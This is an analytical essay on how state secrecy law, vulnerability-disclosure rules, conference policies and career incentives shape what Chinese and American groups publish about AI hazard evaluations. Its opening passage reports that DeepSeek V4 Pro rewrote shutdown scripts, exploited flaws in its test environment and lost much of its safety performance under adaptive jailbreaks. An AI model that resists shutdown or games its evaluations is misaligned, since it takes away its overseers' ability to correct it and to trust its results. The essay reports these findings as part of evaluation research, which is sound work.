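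The jailbreak results are the strongest reason for concern about the open weights. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If Concordia measured both changes on the same scale, guardrails cannot have fully offset the loss of roughly 65 points in the worst-hit area.

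Concordia tested V4 Pro as a "black box", by sending requests through an interface and reading the replies. This is a realistic test of the service DeepSeek sells, but it doesn't show what happens when someone retrains the open weights to remove the refusals. In that case, the capability results matter more than the refusal rates, and V4 Pro did better on capability than on refusals.

The table groups Concordia's summary-page disclosures by layer. The last column lists what an auditor should look for in the full report, a PDF anyone can download, before recording anything as withheld.

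| Layer | On the summary page | To look for in the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Findings for all five areas, percentages for shutdown, point changes for jailbreaks | A score for every test and every comparison model |
| Method | Terms of the commission, type of access, comparison models, checks for contamination | Number of cases and attempts, wording of instructions |
| Questions and answers | A few benchmarks named, no questions | Which sets are public and which are Concordia's own |
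| Code and test environment | Nothing about a release | Whether another group could rebuild the shutdown test |
| Attack prompts | Only how well the jailbreaks worked | Types of jailbreak, without the prompts |
| Logs | Evaluators audited them, no excerpts | Excerpts from shutdown runs |

Concordia's log audit is a strength because it reveals behavior that scores alone would not show. The evaluators looked for refusals, which can make a model seem less capable than it is, and for shortcuts, which can make it seem more capable. The model had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, but they found few exact shortcuts.

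The terms of the commission answer the objection that DeepSeek could have softened the findings, but they leave unclear whether Concordia had the right to publish whatever it found. If a developer can commission several assessments and allow only the favorable ones to be published, the public record could be misleading even if each assessment is honest. A clause guaranteeing publication would prevent this. Concordia also has ties to Z.AI, a competitor in the comparison, with which it wrote its framework for open-weight models.

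The assessment came too late to affect the release. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 13 August (NVIDIA, 2026), so people could download the model for 105 days before Concordia published the finding that it rewrote shutdown scripts. The release date also puts the model within SemiAnalysis's period, and the assessment would count at best among the late results.

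## How state rules limit what can be published

DeepSeek's contract may have limited what Concordia AI could publish about V4 Pro, and the state can also set limits. Chinese authors may face rules on state secrets, software vulnerabilities, biosecurity and data, as well as any review their university requires. Officials wrote most of these rules for other purposes, so authors have to work out how they apply to a set of test questions or an attack log.

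### Who can make something a state secret

The broadest of these rules is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), the Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose current version took effect on 1 May 2024. Under Article 13, a matter should become a state secret if it concerns national security and interests, if a leak could harm them, and if it belongs to one of seven groups. These groups include secrets in science and technology and anything else the national secrecy administration decides to add, so they exclude very little.

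The person handling the matter proposes a secrecy level. A classification officer, either the head of the organization or someone the head has chosen, then approves it. Only some organizations can assign the highest level.

| Level | Harm a leak would do | Longest usual term | Who can assign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and units they authorise |
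| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus bodies of larger cities and units they authorise |
| Secret (秘密) | Some | 10 years | Same as for highly secret |

Officers have to follow lists of secret matters, which the secrecy administration draws up alone or with the ministry concerned. Article 15 requires publication of these lists only "within the relevant scope". Outsiders therefore often can't find out whether a list covers, say, testing AI models on dangerous pathogens.

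Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, so government bodies there can in principle assign all three secrecy levels. Whether Beijing-AISI or Shanghai AI Laboratory can classify its own work doesn't seem to be public. If a body without that authority believes it has produced something secret, Article 17 requires it to protect the material, then immediately ask a body that can decide. A finished paper could therefore go unpublished for a while even though nobody has classified it.

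The law also limits secrecy. Officials can't put a secrecy mark on something that isn't secret, and they can face discipline if wrongly classifying something has serious consequences. The State Council's (2024) rules for implementing the law bar state bodies from classifying anything that other laws require them to make public. But a leak can lead to criminal charges, so an official who is unsure has good reason to withhold information.

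Separate secrecy provisions for science and technology, dating from 2015, call for secrecy if a leak could weaken defence or public security, make the country less competitive in science, hold back its long-term development or damage its foreign relations. The competitiveness criterion could cover a lot of AI research. However, the provisions exclude anything already public in China or abroad, which includes much of the raw material of hazard evaluations, such as CVE entries and WMDP questions, but not new results. A test showing that a particular model can break into software used by a Chinese ministry could become secret even if every flaw used in the test came from the public CVE catalogue.

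Article 36 of the 2024 law also covers data that become secret only when combined. For example, knowing that one power company uses a certain program may be harmless, but listing the programs that all power companies use, along with the models that can break into each, would give attackers a list of targets. This rule is more likely to affect evaluators who collect test cases from many real organisations than those who invent them.

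The law's most disputed category is the *work secret*. Article 64 describes this as a matter that isn't a state secret, but that a state body produces or obtains in its work and whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". Separate measures contain the detailed rules. The lawyer Lester Ross (2024) warns in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the category lacks a clear definition and that officials could interpret it broadly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* accepts that the category is ambiguous but argues that it mainly binds government staff.

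If Geopolitechs is right, the rules on work secrets have little effect on a Fudan professor but could greatly affect CAICT. The results CAICT gets from testing companies' models might count as information obtained on the job, which would give it a legal reason to keep the models anonymous. It also has commercial reasons for anonymity, and no public evidence shows that it has ever relied on the legal reason.

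Under *泄密案件查处办法*, the rules for investigating leaks that took effect in 2018, a secret counts as leaked once it has gone beyond the people allowed to see it, unless someone can prove that no unauthorised person learned it. An author who put a secret file on GitHub and deleted it an hour later would find that almost impossible to prove. A private repository wouldn't avoid the problem, because sending state secrets over the internet without approved protection counts as a leak in itself.

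### What a university checks

Under Article 35, state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets have to check information for secrets before making it public. For students' theses, several universities have published the steps. Tsinghua University's *清华大学研究生学位论文保密管理办法* (2021) covers theses that involve state secrets, and requires a decision before the student presents the research proposal:

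1. The student applies on a set form.
2. The supervisor proposes a level and has to base it on existing classification rules.
3. The department's classification officer decides. If the department has no such officer, its head of secrecy work reviews the case and the university's research administration decides.

If the secret material comes from a project outside Tsinghua, the outside organisation is generally responsible for secrecy and the supervisor signs an undertaking.

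A thesis usually becomes secret because the research behind it was secret. Under the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院大学涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理实施细则*, a thesis is secret if it came from a classified project or if its content involves state secrets, and the university has to publish all others. A student with ordinary funding who runs public biology questions through an open-weight model would normally never enter the secrecy procedure.

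Other universities have a broader category between secret and public. Sun Yat-sen University's *中山大学研究生学位论文保密管理暂行办法* (2018) lets the university temporarily withhold a thesis that contains trade secrets, intellectual property or "sensitive information", even if it contains no state secrets. Northwest A&F University's *西北农林科技大学保密工作暂行办法* has a similar category of "internal matters", and its secrecy committee also approves publicity and exchanges with foreigners. An attack log could plausibly count as sensitive information. Readers couldn't tell from a thesis's absence alone whether it was withheld because of a state secret, a patent application or a supervisor's caution.

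Papers go through a different check, often a single form. A Chinese radar journal uses *保密审查证明* (2024), a certificate on which the first author's institution declares that a paper contains no secrets and is fit for open publication. The declaration covers the text, figures, data, algorithms and publicity material, and the institution's secrecy office stamps the certificate. *保密审查单*, a notice from an engineering journal, requires a similar stamped form. Authors who don't have the form yet can upload an undertaking signed by all of them, but the submission system won't accept a paper with neither.

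Both journals publish in fields close to weapons research, so their forms don't show what a computer science department requires. Practice evidently varies. One university group's submission form requires every author to vouch for the paper's honesty and the supervisor to approve its academic quality and funding, but it has no line for secrecy. arXiv and GitHub don't require a secrecy certificate, so an author who posts there goes through a secrecy check only if the university or the funder requires one.

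Secrecy officers check whether material is a Chinese state secret, so even a careful review can miss hazardous content. A protocol for growing a dangerous virus, copied from an American journal, would pass. One stamp also covers every part of an evaluation, and an officer is unlikely to read an agent's code or thousands of logged commands. A stamped certificate is therefore not good evidence that anyone weighed the risks of releasing those files.

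### Flaws in software

The rules on software flaws are more specific. The industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them as current law. The rules cover companies that provide hardware or software, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws (Duan and Xie, 2021, *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评*). An evaluator whose model finds a flaw would be in the last group.

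The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes the best-known rule as mandatory disclosure to the state within two days of a bug report. This could suggest that researchers have to file the report, but Mok's (2021) summary in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* makes clearer that the duty is the product provider's. The rules only encourage other people to report flaws to the provider. Still, a researcher who tells a Chinese company about a flaw should expect the industry ministry to know about it within days.

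Researchers do face binding limits when they publish. Under Article 9:

- They can't publish a flaw before the provider has offered a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they have to assess this with the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries, which evaluate the case first.
- They have to publish a fix or protective measures together with the flaw.
- They can't publish details of flaws in networks and systems that an operator is running.
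- They can't publish or supply programs made specifically for exploiting flaws to harm network security.
- They can't give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's provider.
- During major national events, they need the public security ministry's consent to publish flaws at all.

The ban on exploit programs is the hardest of these to apply to AI research. An attack agent can test a company's own defences as well as break into somebody else's, so its developers can argue that it isn't made "specifically" for harm. That argument is weaker for a script that only takes over one product. The Cybersecurity Law, most recently amended in October 2025 according to JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026), contains a similar ban on tools made for intrusion. Chinese universities have still announced releases of attack agents and practice networks, and no prosecution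 over such a release seems to be public. Either officials read the ban narrowly or they haven't looked closely at these releases.

### One paper, with and without a new flaw

Suppose a team at a Shanghai university tests five AI models on 20 known flaws, in the style of PACEbench. All 20 are already public, with CVE numbers and fixes. The work has ordinary research funding, so it is not part of a classified project. The university may ask for a certificate, which the secrecy office should readily approve.

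The vulnerability rules don't prevent the paper's publication either. The providers have published their fixes, and the team can meet the duty to include protective measures by naming the fixed version of each program. It can also release the practice targets, because they run on its own machines and not on an operator's network. The working exploits are the only item the rules might bar, and the team could withhold them and still publish everything a reader needs to understand the results.

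Suppose that during the last run, one of the models uses a previously unknown flaw to get past a web firewall made by a Chinese company. The team notices on a Monday and tells the company the same day. By Wednesday, the company must report the flaw to the industry ministry, including the product's name and version and the extent of the possible harm. The team can't publish the flaw until the company has a fix, unless the team goes through the ministries. The rules don't specify how long the team may have to wait.

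The team also has to be careful about sharing its work abroad. Sending a full draft to a co-author in London gives an undisclosed flaw to a foreigner. Submitting the draft to an American conference does too, because the reviewers may be anywhere. A gated release doesn't solve the problem, since Hugging Face is an American company and the team might approve foreign users. The team could still submit the results on the 20 known flaws and leave out the firewall.

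Testing may itself send details of a flaw abroad. If the model that finds the flaw runs on an American company's servers, every command and reply passes through them, and the company may hold the full record before the team has read it. It is unclear whether the ban covers this, because the team did not choose to share anything. A cautious team would test unpatched products only with open-weight models on its own computers.

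| Material | Known flaws only | With the new flaw, before a fix | With the new flaw, after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Can be open | Can be open if they don't give the flaw away | Can be open |
| Description of the flaw | Already public | Only to the provider and the Chinese authorities | Can be open, with the fix |
| Practice targets | Can be open | Withhold the firewall | Can be open |
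| Working exploits | Doubtful | Withhold | Doubtful |
| Logs | Remove working exploits | Withhold for the firewall | Remove working exploits |

The team would have done much of this without the rules, because responsible researchers anywhere usually wait for a fix before publishing. The Chinese rules differ mainly in telling the state about the flaw early and keeping it from foreigners until it is public. Critics worry that security agencies could use a reported flaw before it is fixed. If the team publishes six months late and leaves out its exploits, a reader can't tell from the paper whether the team was following the law or ordinary good practice.

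### Biological and personal data

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, mainly covers laboratories, diseases and biological samples. It bans helping anyone obtain biological weapons, and requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used to make such weapons. An answer key on growing a listed virus is closer to what these provisions are meant to control than a list of requests that a model should refuse. However, the law has no procedure for approving test questions, and a biology exam would be hard to classify as help with a weapon.

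The law affects laboratory experiments more directly. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk and requires approval or registration for high- and medium-risk work. An uplift study in which volunteers carry out real procedures with and without an AI model could need such approval, whereas a multiple-choice test wouldn't. This is one reason published Chinese work might include fewer uplift studies, though they are also expensive and slow everywhere.

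Under separate rules for genetic data, anyone who gives foreign organisations access to information on Chinese people's genetic resources must first report this to the government and submit a copy of the information. A DNA-reading test built from the genomes of Chinese patients could be covered, but one with invented sequences, like the 20-letter example at the start, would not. China's export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses also cover technical data, so publishing a detailed production protocol for a controlled toxin could raise export-control concerns as well as safety ones.

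The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the network data regulations in force since January 2025, protect data according to the harm that a leak or misuse could do. "Important data" need a security assessment before they leave the country. But an organisation doesn't have to seek this assessment for data that no authority has identified as important, either publicly or to the organisation directly. Authors can therefore assume that an ordinary question set doesn't need one unless an authority says otherwise.

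Privacy law is more likely to matter in practice. To publish the conversations from its persuasion experiment, Shanghai AI Laboratory would need the participants' consent or would have to anonymize the records, which is difficult with free conversation. A European university would face much the same problem, so missing transcripts are poor evidence of state secrecy.

### When secrecy is the explanation

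All these rules could explain gaps in Chinese publications, but showing that they do requires separating three kinds of evidence. A rule that forbids disclosure shows that officials could have stopped a release. A documented case in which officials or a publisher acted on such a rule shows that they stopped at least one. The absence of material is compatible with secrecy, but usually also with several more ordinary explanations.

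In neighbouring fields, secrecy officials have investigated several leaks in which classified theses ended up online. In one case, a university classified a master's thesis for five years and posted it on its library website when that period ended. The student's employer then found that the content was still secret.

A well-known case involving the software rules began in late 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended its security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too. The sanction was mild, and Alibaba wasn't the program's provider, so the two-day deadline may not strictly have applied. Even so, any Chinese laboratory that uses an AI model to find a software flaw will probably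 remember the case.

The closest case to a ban on a whole research topic concerns the origin of Covid-19. In April 2020, CNN reported on notices from two Chinese universities, one of them Fudan, about a central government order on such papers. Researchers needed approval from their university, the education ministry and a government task force before submitting. The case shows that the state can quickly impose strict review on one subject, and that such an order can leave traces, since both notices appeared online before the universities removed them.

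By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public record of Chinese officials blocking an AI hazard evaluation, forcing its withdrawal or punishing its authors under these rules. Given how many Chinese groups publish on the subject, this is moderately good evidence against a broad ban. But it is poor evidence about individual papers, because outsiders would not know if an author dropped a section after a private conversation with the secrecy office.

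None of the seven areas in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report is nuclear, but that alone is little evidence that secrecy rules kept nuclear tests out. The law covers defence secrets, so it could explain the omission, but there are other possible explanations. The laboratory took its biology and chemistry questions from public sets, and WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), despite its name, has no nuclear questions. Evaluators may also see less point in testing nuclear advice because building a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are harder to get than advice.

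China's secrecy rules evidently allow some public discussion of AI's weapons risks, because state-backed bodies have named those risks in a public document. Zhang and colleagues describe this document, the official AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and the national cybersecurity emergency team published. It lists the spread of nuclear weapons among the risks of AI, and its 2025 version warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The rules could still forbid publishing a detailed test.

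A rough calculation shows how far the gap should move a reader. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% belief that secrecy rules keep Chinese laboratories from publishing nuclear tests. If they do, a report would almost certainly have no nuclear category, say with a probability of 95%. If they don't, the category might still be missing 70% of the time, for the other reasons above. These three numbers are invented, but they give:

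(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75 = 0.25

The belief rises from 20% to 25%. It would rise much more if nuclear tests were common elsewhere, because the gap would then need a special explanation.

Companies' missing documents also need to be compared across countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of them had not done so, including all three of the Chinese companies they count among the signatories. Chinese secrecy law does not explain the other five cases. The Chinese rate is still worse, at three out of three against five out of 17, but with only three companies the difference could be chance.

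For better evidence than the absence of material, an auditor can check the version histories on arXiv and GitHub, which can show when authors withdrew a paper or removed a file. Withdrawal notices on arXiv sometimes give the reason. If several unrelated groups deleted the same kind of material in the same week, a common order would be a likely explanation. The auditor can also ask the authors, but a refusal to answer proves little because Chinese authors may not be free to discuss a secrecy decision.

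### American secrecy, old and new

Western states also restrict what evaluators can publish, and the American rule on nuclear information is in one way stricter than the Chinese law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fuel is restricted from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government. Under the Chinese law, someone must first decide that a matter is secret.

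The American rule has a documented effect on AI hazard evaluations. Anthropic tests its models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company said that it doesn't publish the results of these tests, and that the agency shares only high-level findings with it to protect sensitive information. Readers therefore know that the tests exist, who runs them and why the results are missing, but they have no such information about Shanghai AI Laboratory's missing nuclear category.

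The most recent American dispute concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers were testing what unreleased models could do, so the work counts as a hazard evaluation. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

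The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had also asked for a pause in the research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Google's work had stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

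The companies' statement of 5 December doesn't mention a request or a pause. In it, they endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That sounds like an objection to a pause, but the companies could hold this view and still have stopped work when asked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

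The companies filtered what they released. They told the public that the weaknesses exist, that the newer "post-quantum" standards don't share them, and that they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings. People who run computer systems can act on the published information, while attackers learn that the weaknesses exist but not how to find them.

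The three kinds of evidence show state influence more clearly in America than in China. The American companies confirm that they consulted the government about disclosure, and several news organisations have reported the request to pause. But the difference in the public record is partly due to the press, since American reporters can publish leaks about the NSA with much less risk than Chinese reporters would face for writing about their own secrecy administration. The American record is also incomplete. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

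The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Early access for the NSA would resemble the Chinese two-day deadline, since in both cases the state learns about a weakness before most of the people who depend on the broken system. Unlike authors subject to the Chinese duty, who can read the published regulation before they start, American researchers don't yet know what the NSA will require.

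## Why researchers publish early and openly

Many Chinese groups post hazard evaluations on a public server within weeks of finishing them. Secrecy rules may explain why a paper is missing a section, but they don't explain why groups publish so quickly and openly. Most of the likely reasons would be familiar to Western academics, and a few come from Chinese policy.

### Getting there first

Results on AI models go out of date quickly, so researchers who wait for peer review publish outdated results. Shanghai AI Laboratory finished its tests on 10 July 2025 and posted the report twelve days later. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, set a 6 May deadline for this year's full papers and meets in December, so a team that waited for the meeting would present results at least seven months old. If the length of cyber task that models can finish kept doubling every four months,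 models could by then handle tasks about 3.4 times as long.

Publishing early also earns researchers credit for being first. Fudan University posted its first self-replication paper in December 2024, four months before UK AISI's RepliBench. RepliBench gives a fuller account of what self-replication would take, but Fudan can prove with a dated arXiv entry that it published first.

Competition has grown too. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, written for arXiv, Boboris (2026) reported that the server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A group that withholds a benchmark for six months now runs a greater risk that someone else will publish a similar one.

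This explains why researchers publish early, but not why they publish openly. The paper alone secures the credit, so researchers can release the code later, when they have time to tidy it up, which is probably why many repositories are marked "coming soon".

### Conference deadlines and rules on code

The PACEbench team most likely wrote its paper for the ICLR conference deadline and released it publicly after submitting it. The team collected its human pass rates in September 2025, ICLR closed submissions on 24 September, and the preprint appeared in October. The preprint gave readers the results sooner, but it included an impossible score that the conference version seems to have corrected.

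Conferences also give authors a reason to release files. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* site has a separate call for papers on evaluations and datasets, and another on reproducibility. In 2025, the organisers of the equivalent datasets track required data and code with each paper and could reject a submission without them before review. In the main track, a missing repository was grounds for rejection only if the code was central to the paper, as it is for a new benchmark. Since its 2025 edition, the USENIX Security conference has expected authors to share their material by default and to justify whatever they withhold.

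These rules leave some room for caution. In NeurIPS's standard checklist, authors explain how they have safeguarded data or models with a high risk of misuse, and restricted access is an acceptable answer. A team could therefore restrict access to a hazardous answer key and still submit the paper. But somebody then has to read the access requests, and a team close to the deadline may well make the key public instead.

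The conference rules apply to everyone who submits, so they can't cause differences between countries, though they can cause differences between universities and companies, because a company can publish its results in a system card without submitting to a conference.

### How Chinese universities count papers

For years, Chinese universities relied heavily on the Science Citation Index (SCI), a commercial index of journals, when hiring, promoting and rewarding researchers. Two sets of measures in February 2020 were meant to stop this. In one, *关于规范高等学校 SCI 论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (2020), the education and science ministries told universities not to use the number of SCI papers, their citations or the journal's impact factor as a direct basis for judging anyone. They also told universities to end rewards based directly on these figures and to stop making them a precondition for hiring, and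 advised against requiring students to publish SCI papers to graduate.

The second document, the science ministry's *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (2020), covers state-funded projects, laboratories and prizes. Under its rules, researchers in basic science submit a few "representative works" for peer review instead of a full list. The limit is five papers for a project and 20 per assessment period for a national key laboratory. At least a third of a researcher's representative papers should in principle come from Chinese journals. Assessors no longer judge applied research mainly by papers and can consider software, datasets and technical reports.

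An AI hazard evaluation could count under either heading. One of the ministry's three kinds of "high-quality paper" is a paper presented at a top conference in China or abroad. Each institution's academic committee decides which conferences qualify, and many computer science departments follow a China Computer Federation list that grades conferences A, B or C. The measures don't mention preprints, so a paper that exists only on arXiv has no official standing, though it might still impress a committee.

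The measures also reward researchers when others use their work, which gives them a reason to release benchmarks publicly, since it is difficult to adopt a benchmark you can't download. A result with some academic influence or practical effect can get a weight of up to 10% in an assessment, one with major academic influence up to 30%, and one already in use that has contributed greatly to the economy, society and national security up to 50%. A benchmark that became the basis of a national safety standard could reasonably qualify for the highest weight.

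It is less clear how far practice has changed. The science ministry's measures were a trial, with a review due after a year. In September 2022, eight ministries conceded in *关于开展科技人才评价改革试点的工作方案* (2022), a plan for pilot schemes in Shanghai and five other places, that the old standards had gone but proper new ones were not yet in place. The following year, a librarian at Sichuan University was still telling researchers in *学术评价与期刊分级* (2023) that the main method of academic assessment in China was judging a paper by its journal, a practice the ministries had told universities to abandon.

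The best evidence that conference papers count today is a dispute between NeurIPS and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientific societies. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would refuse papers from researchers at any organisation under American sanctions. CAST's *Statement* (2026), issued on 27 March, ended CAST's funding for scholars to attend and said it would no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. This exclusion would have had no effect unless such papers normally counted. NeurIPS withdrew the rule the same day and apologised, as Baptista reported for Reuters. It is unclear whether CAST then restored the papers' status.

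Universities also keep their own lists. Zhejiang University's (2026) list for undergraduates includes USENIX Security and two other major security conferences, where a cyberattack evaluation would fit well. A student who wants to publish at USENIX Security has to follow its rules on sharing material, regardless of the university's views on openness.

Together, these documents make it plausible that researchers publish early and openly for ordinary career reasons. The preprint gives a group priority and readers, and the conference version gives it a publication to list on assessment forms. The documents don't show that any particular author had promotion in mind.

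### Citations and an audience abroad

Researchers abroad read Chinese preprints, mostly on arXiv. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Academic and social dual-dimension assessment of preprint impact*, counted citations of Chinese preprints in international papers for 2024. Tsinghua University had the most, with 1,049, followed by Peking University with 1,010 and Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 827. Fudan had 402. Of the 5,462 citations to the ten most cited universities, 5,412 (99%) were to papers on arXiv. These figures cover all subjects, and AI safety must be a small part of them.

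Releasing a test set should bring more citations than describing one, because everyone who runs it has to cite it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, cited SciKnowEval and SOSBench because it ran both. But nobody seems to have measured this effect for hazard evaluations, and a simple comparison of citation counts would be misleading, since well-funded groups may both release more code and write better papers. Several leading Western companies use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test even though it is gated, but a little-known group can't count on companies applying for access, so it has more to gain from an open release.

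Some of the intended readers are probably in government. Shanghai AI Laboratory posted its first risk report on 22 July 2025 and a revised version on 26 July, the day the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai. Version 1.5 came out in February 2026, the month of an international AI summit in New Delhi. AI summits are so frequent that the February overlap is very weak evidence of deliberate timing, though the same-day match in July is slightly stronger. The audience has also grown since. Concordia AI's newsletter lists a China–US dialogue on AI that began in May 2026, and a safety forum in Shanghai that summer where the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, appeared alongside the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Published test results give a Chinese delegation evidence to present at such meetings.

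Tsinghua University's page for the July report lists it among Zhou's publications, with an arXiv entry in place of a journal. A note adds that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work and that later research has cited it. Whoever wrote the note thought foreign uptake was worth mentioning but did not name the institutions. The page's links to the previous and next publications lead to papers on Yangtze hydropower and urban growth, so little can be inferred from how the page was put together. The note was also written a year after the report, so it is not reliable evidence of why the laboratory published.

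### State support for open source

Beijing has encouraged open release in general terms. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) promises to support open-source communities that share models, tools and datasets. It encourages universities to give students credit for open-source contributions and to recognise such contributions among professors' achievements. It also calls for "internationally influential" open-source projects and for treating AI as an international public good.

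A professor at a university that followed this advice would get formal credit for a GitHub repository as well as for the paper. But the State Council only encouraged universities to do this, and it didn't mention hazard evaluations. The policy also can't explain the best-known cases, because the government released it on 26 August 2025, after SciKnowEval, both Fudan papers on self-replication and the first Shanghai report had come out. It could have influenced later work such as AgentCyberRange, Fudan's set of practice networks, but AgentCyberRange gives a scientific reason for its emphasis on openness.

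Policy can also discourage openness. In October 2026, Concordia AI told its readers that China's new export controls on AI were "not the end of open weight", which suggests that some readers had feared they would be.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Moderators had complained about thin papers and about "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several submissions. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. 闻乐 points out that a rejected paper still counts toward the limit.

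The limit hasn't reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies to the person who submits, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the limit began.

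Nobody seems to have studied the limit's effect on hazard evaluations, but it is probably small. Even if the limit had applied in April 2026, 29 people could have submitted all 57 Chinese safety papers that Concordia counted. It would most affect small groups in which one student handles every submission.

The limit could make auditing slightly easier. Replacing an existing paper doesn't count toward it, and arXiv allows replacements freely until the fifth version, then restricts them to one a week. A group with few submissions left now has a reason to post an update like version 1.5 of the Shanghai report as a replacement, where readers of the original would find it.

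### Country or type of institution?

If these incentives explain much of the openness, universities in different countries should behave alike, and universities should differ from companies in the same country. The table below is a rough check of this. It includes only evaluations already discussed whose owners wrote their own test material and for which there is some record of whether they share it. For universities, it includes one science set and one cyberattack set from each country. There were fewer government and company evaluations to choose from, and the only American government test that fits covers software engineering, so it isn't itself a hazard test.

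| Test material | Owner | Country | Release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Zhejiang University, with Tencent | China | Open |
| AgentCyberRange | Fudan University | China | Described as released |
| SOSBench | American universities | US | Open |
| CVE-Bench | University of Illinois group | US | Targets open, reference exploits withheld |
| PACEbench | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | China | Described as released |
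| Coding safety tests | CAICT | China | Prompts not found |
| Software engineering test | CAISI | US | Withheld |
| Self-replication and cyberattack tests | DeepSeek | China | Not found, and no results either |
| Biology proxy sets | Meta | US | Withheld, results published |

All four university sets are at least mostly open or described as released, while neither company's is. Three of the five Chinese sets and two of the four US sets meet that description, so the type of institution separates the cases much better than the country does. Nine hand-picked examples can't establish a general rule. Replacing CAICT's tests with Beijing-AISI's ForesightSafety Bench would raise the Chinese figure to four out of five, and two of the Chinese entries depend on files that an auditor would still have to open.

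Country makes more difference to whether results are published, but only among companies. The leading American developers usually publish hazard scores for their main models. Chinese companies seldom did until recently, even allowing for the many minor releases behind SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6%. Claims that the Chinese are more open about AI hazards are based on universities and leave out these companies.

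State-backed bodies are hard to place in this comparison. Shanghai AI Laboratory has university ties and publishes much as a university department does. It wrote PACEbench with researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and its director has a Tsinghua publication list. CAICT answers to a ministry and certifies companies' products, so it has little to gain from publishing at ICLR. Whether a body publishes early and openly probably depends more on who employs its researchers, and what they need for their next job, than on whether the state funds it.

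The universities' sets in the table are also less hazardous than Meta's, so the hazard of the material, rather than the type of institution, may explain which sets are released. Hazard does seem to decide this among the nonprofits, where the type of institution is the same. FutureHouse released its everyday laboratory questions, while SecureBio restricted access to its virology test. Separating the two explanations would require a university with an answer key as sensitive as SecureBio's, and the table doesn't include one.

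### Work that never reaches arXiv

Comparing only published work can make two countries look different even when their researchers keep the same amount of material private. Suppose researchers complete 100 evaluations in each of two countries, A and B. In both countries, they release everything from the 60 that are fairly harmless and keep the material from the 40 hazardous ones private. Researchers in A say nothing about those 40, while researchers in B publish the scores and explain that they are withholding the questions.

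In a hypothetical example, country A releases the material for all 60 of its publications, and country B for 60 of its 100. A reader who counts publications would find A perfectly open and B rather secretive, even though both released the same files and B told the public more. Something like this may affect the comparison between China and the West. Meta's proxy sets count against American openness because Meta described them. If a Chinese company has similar sets but has never mentioned them, they don't count against Chinese openness.

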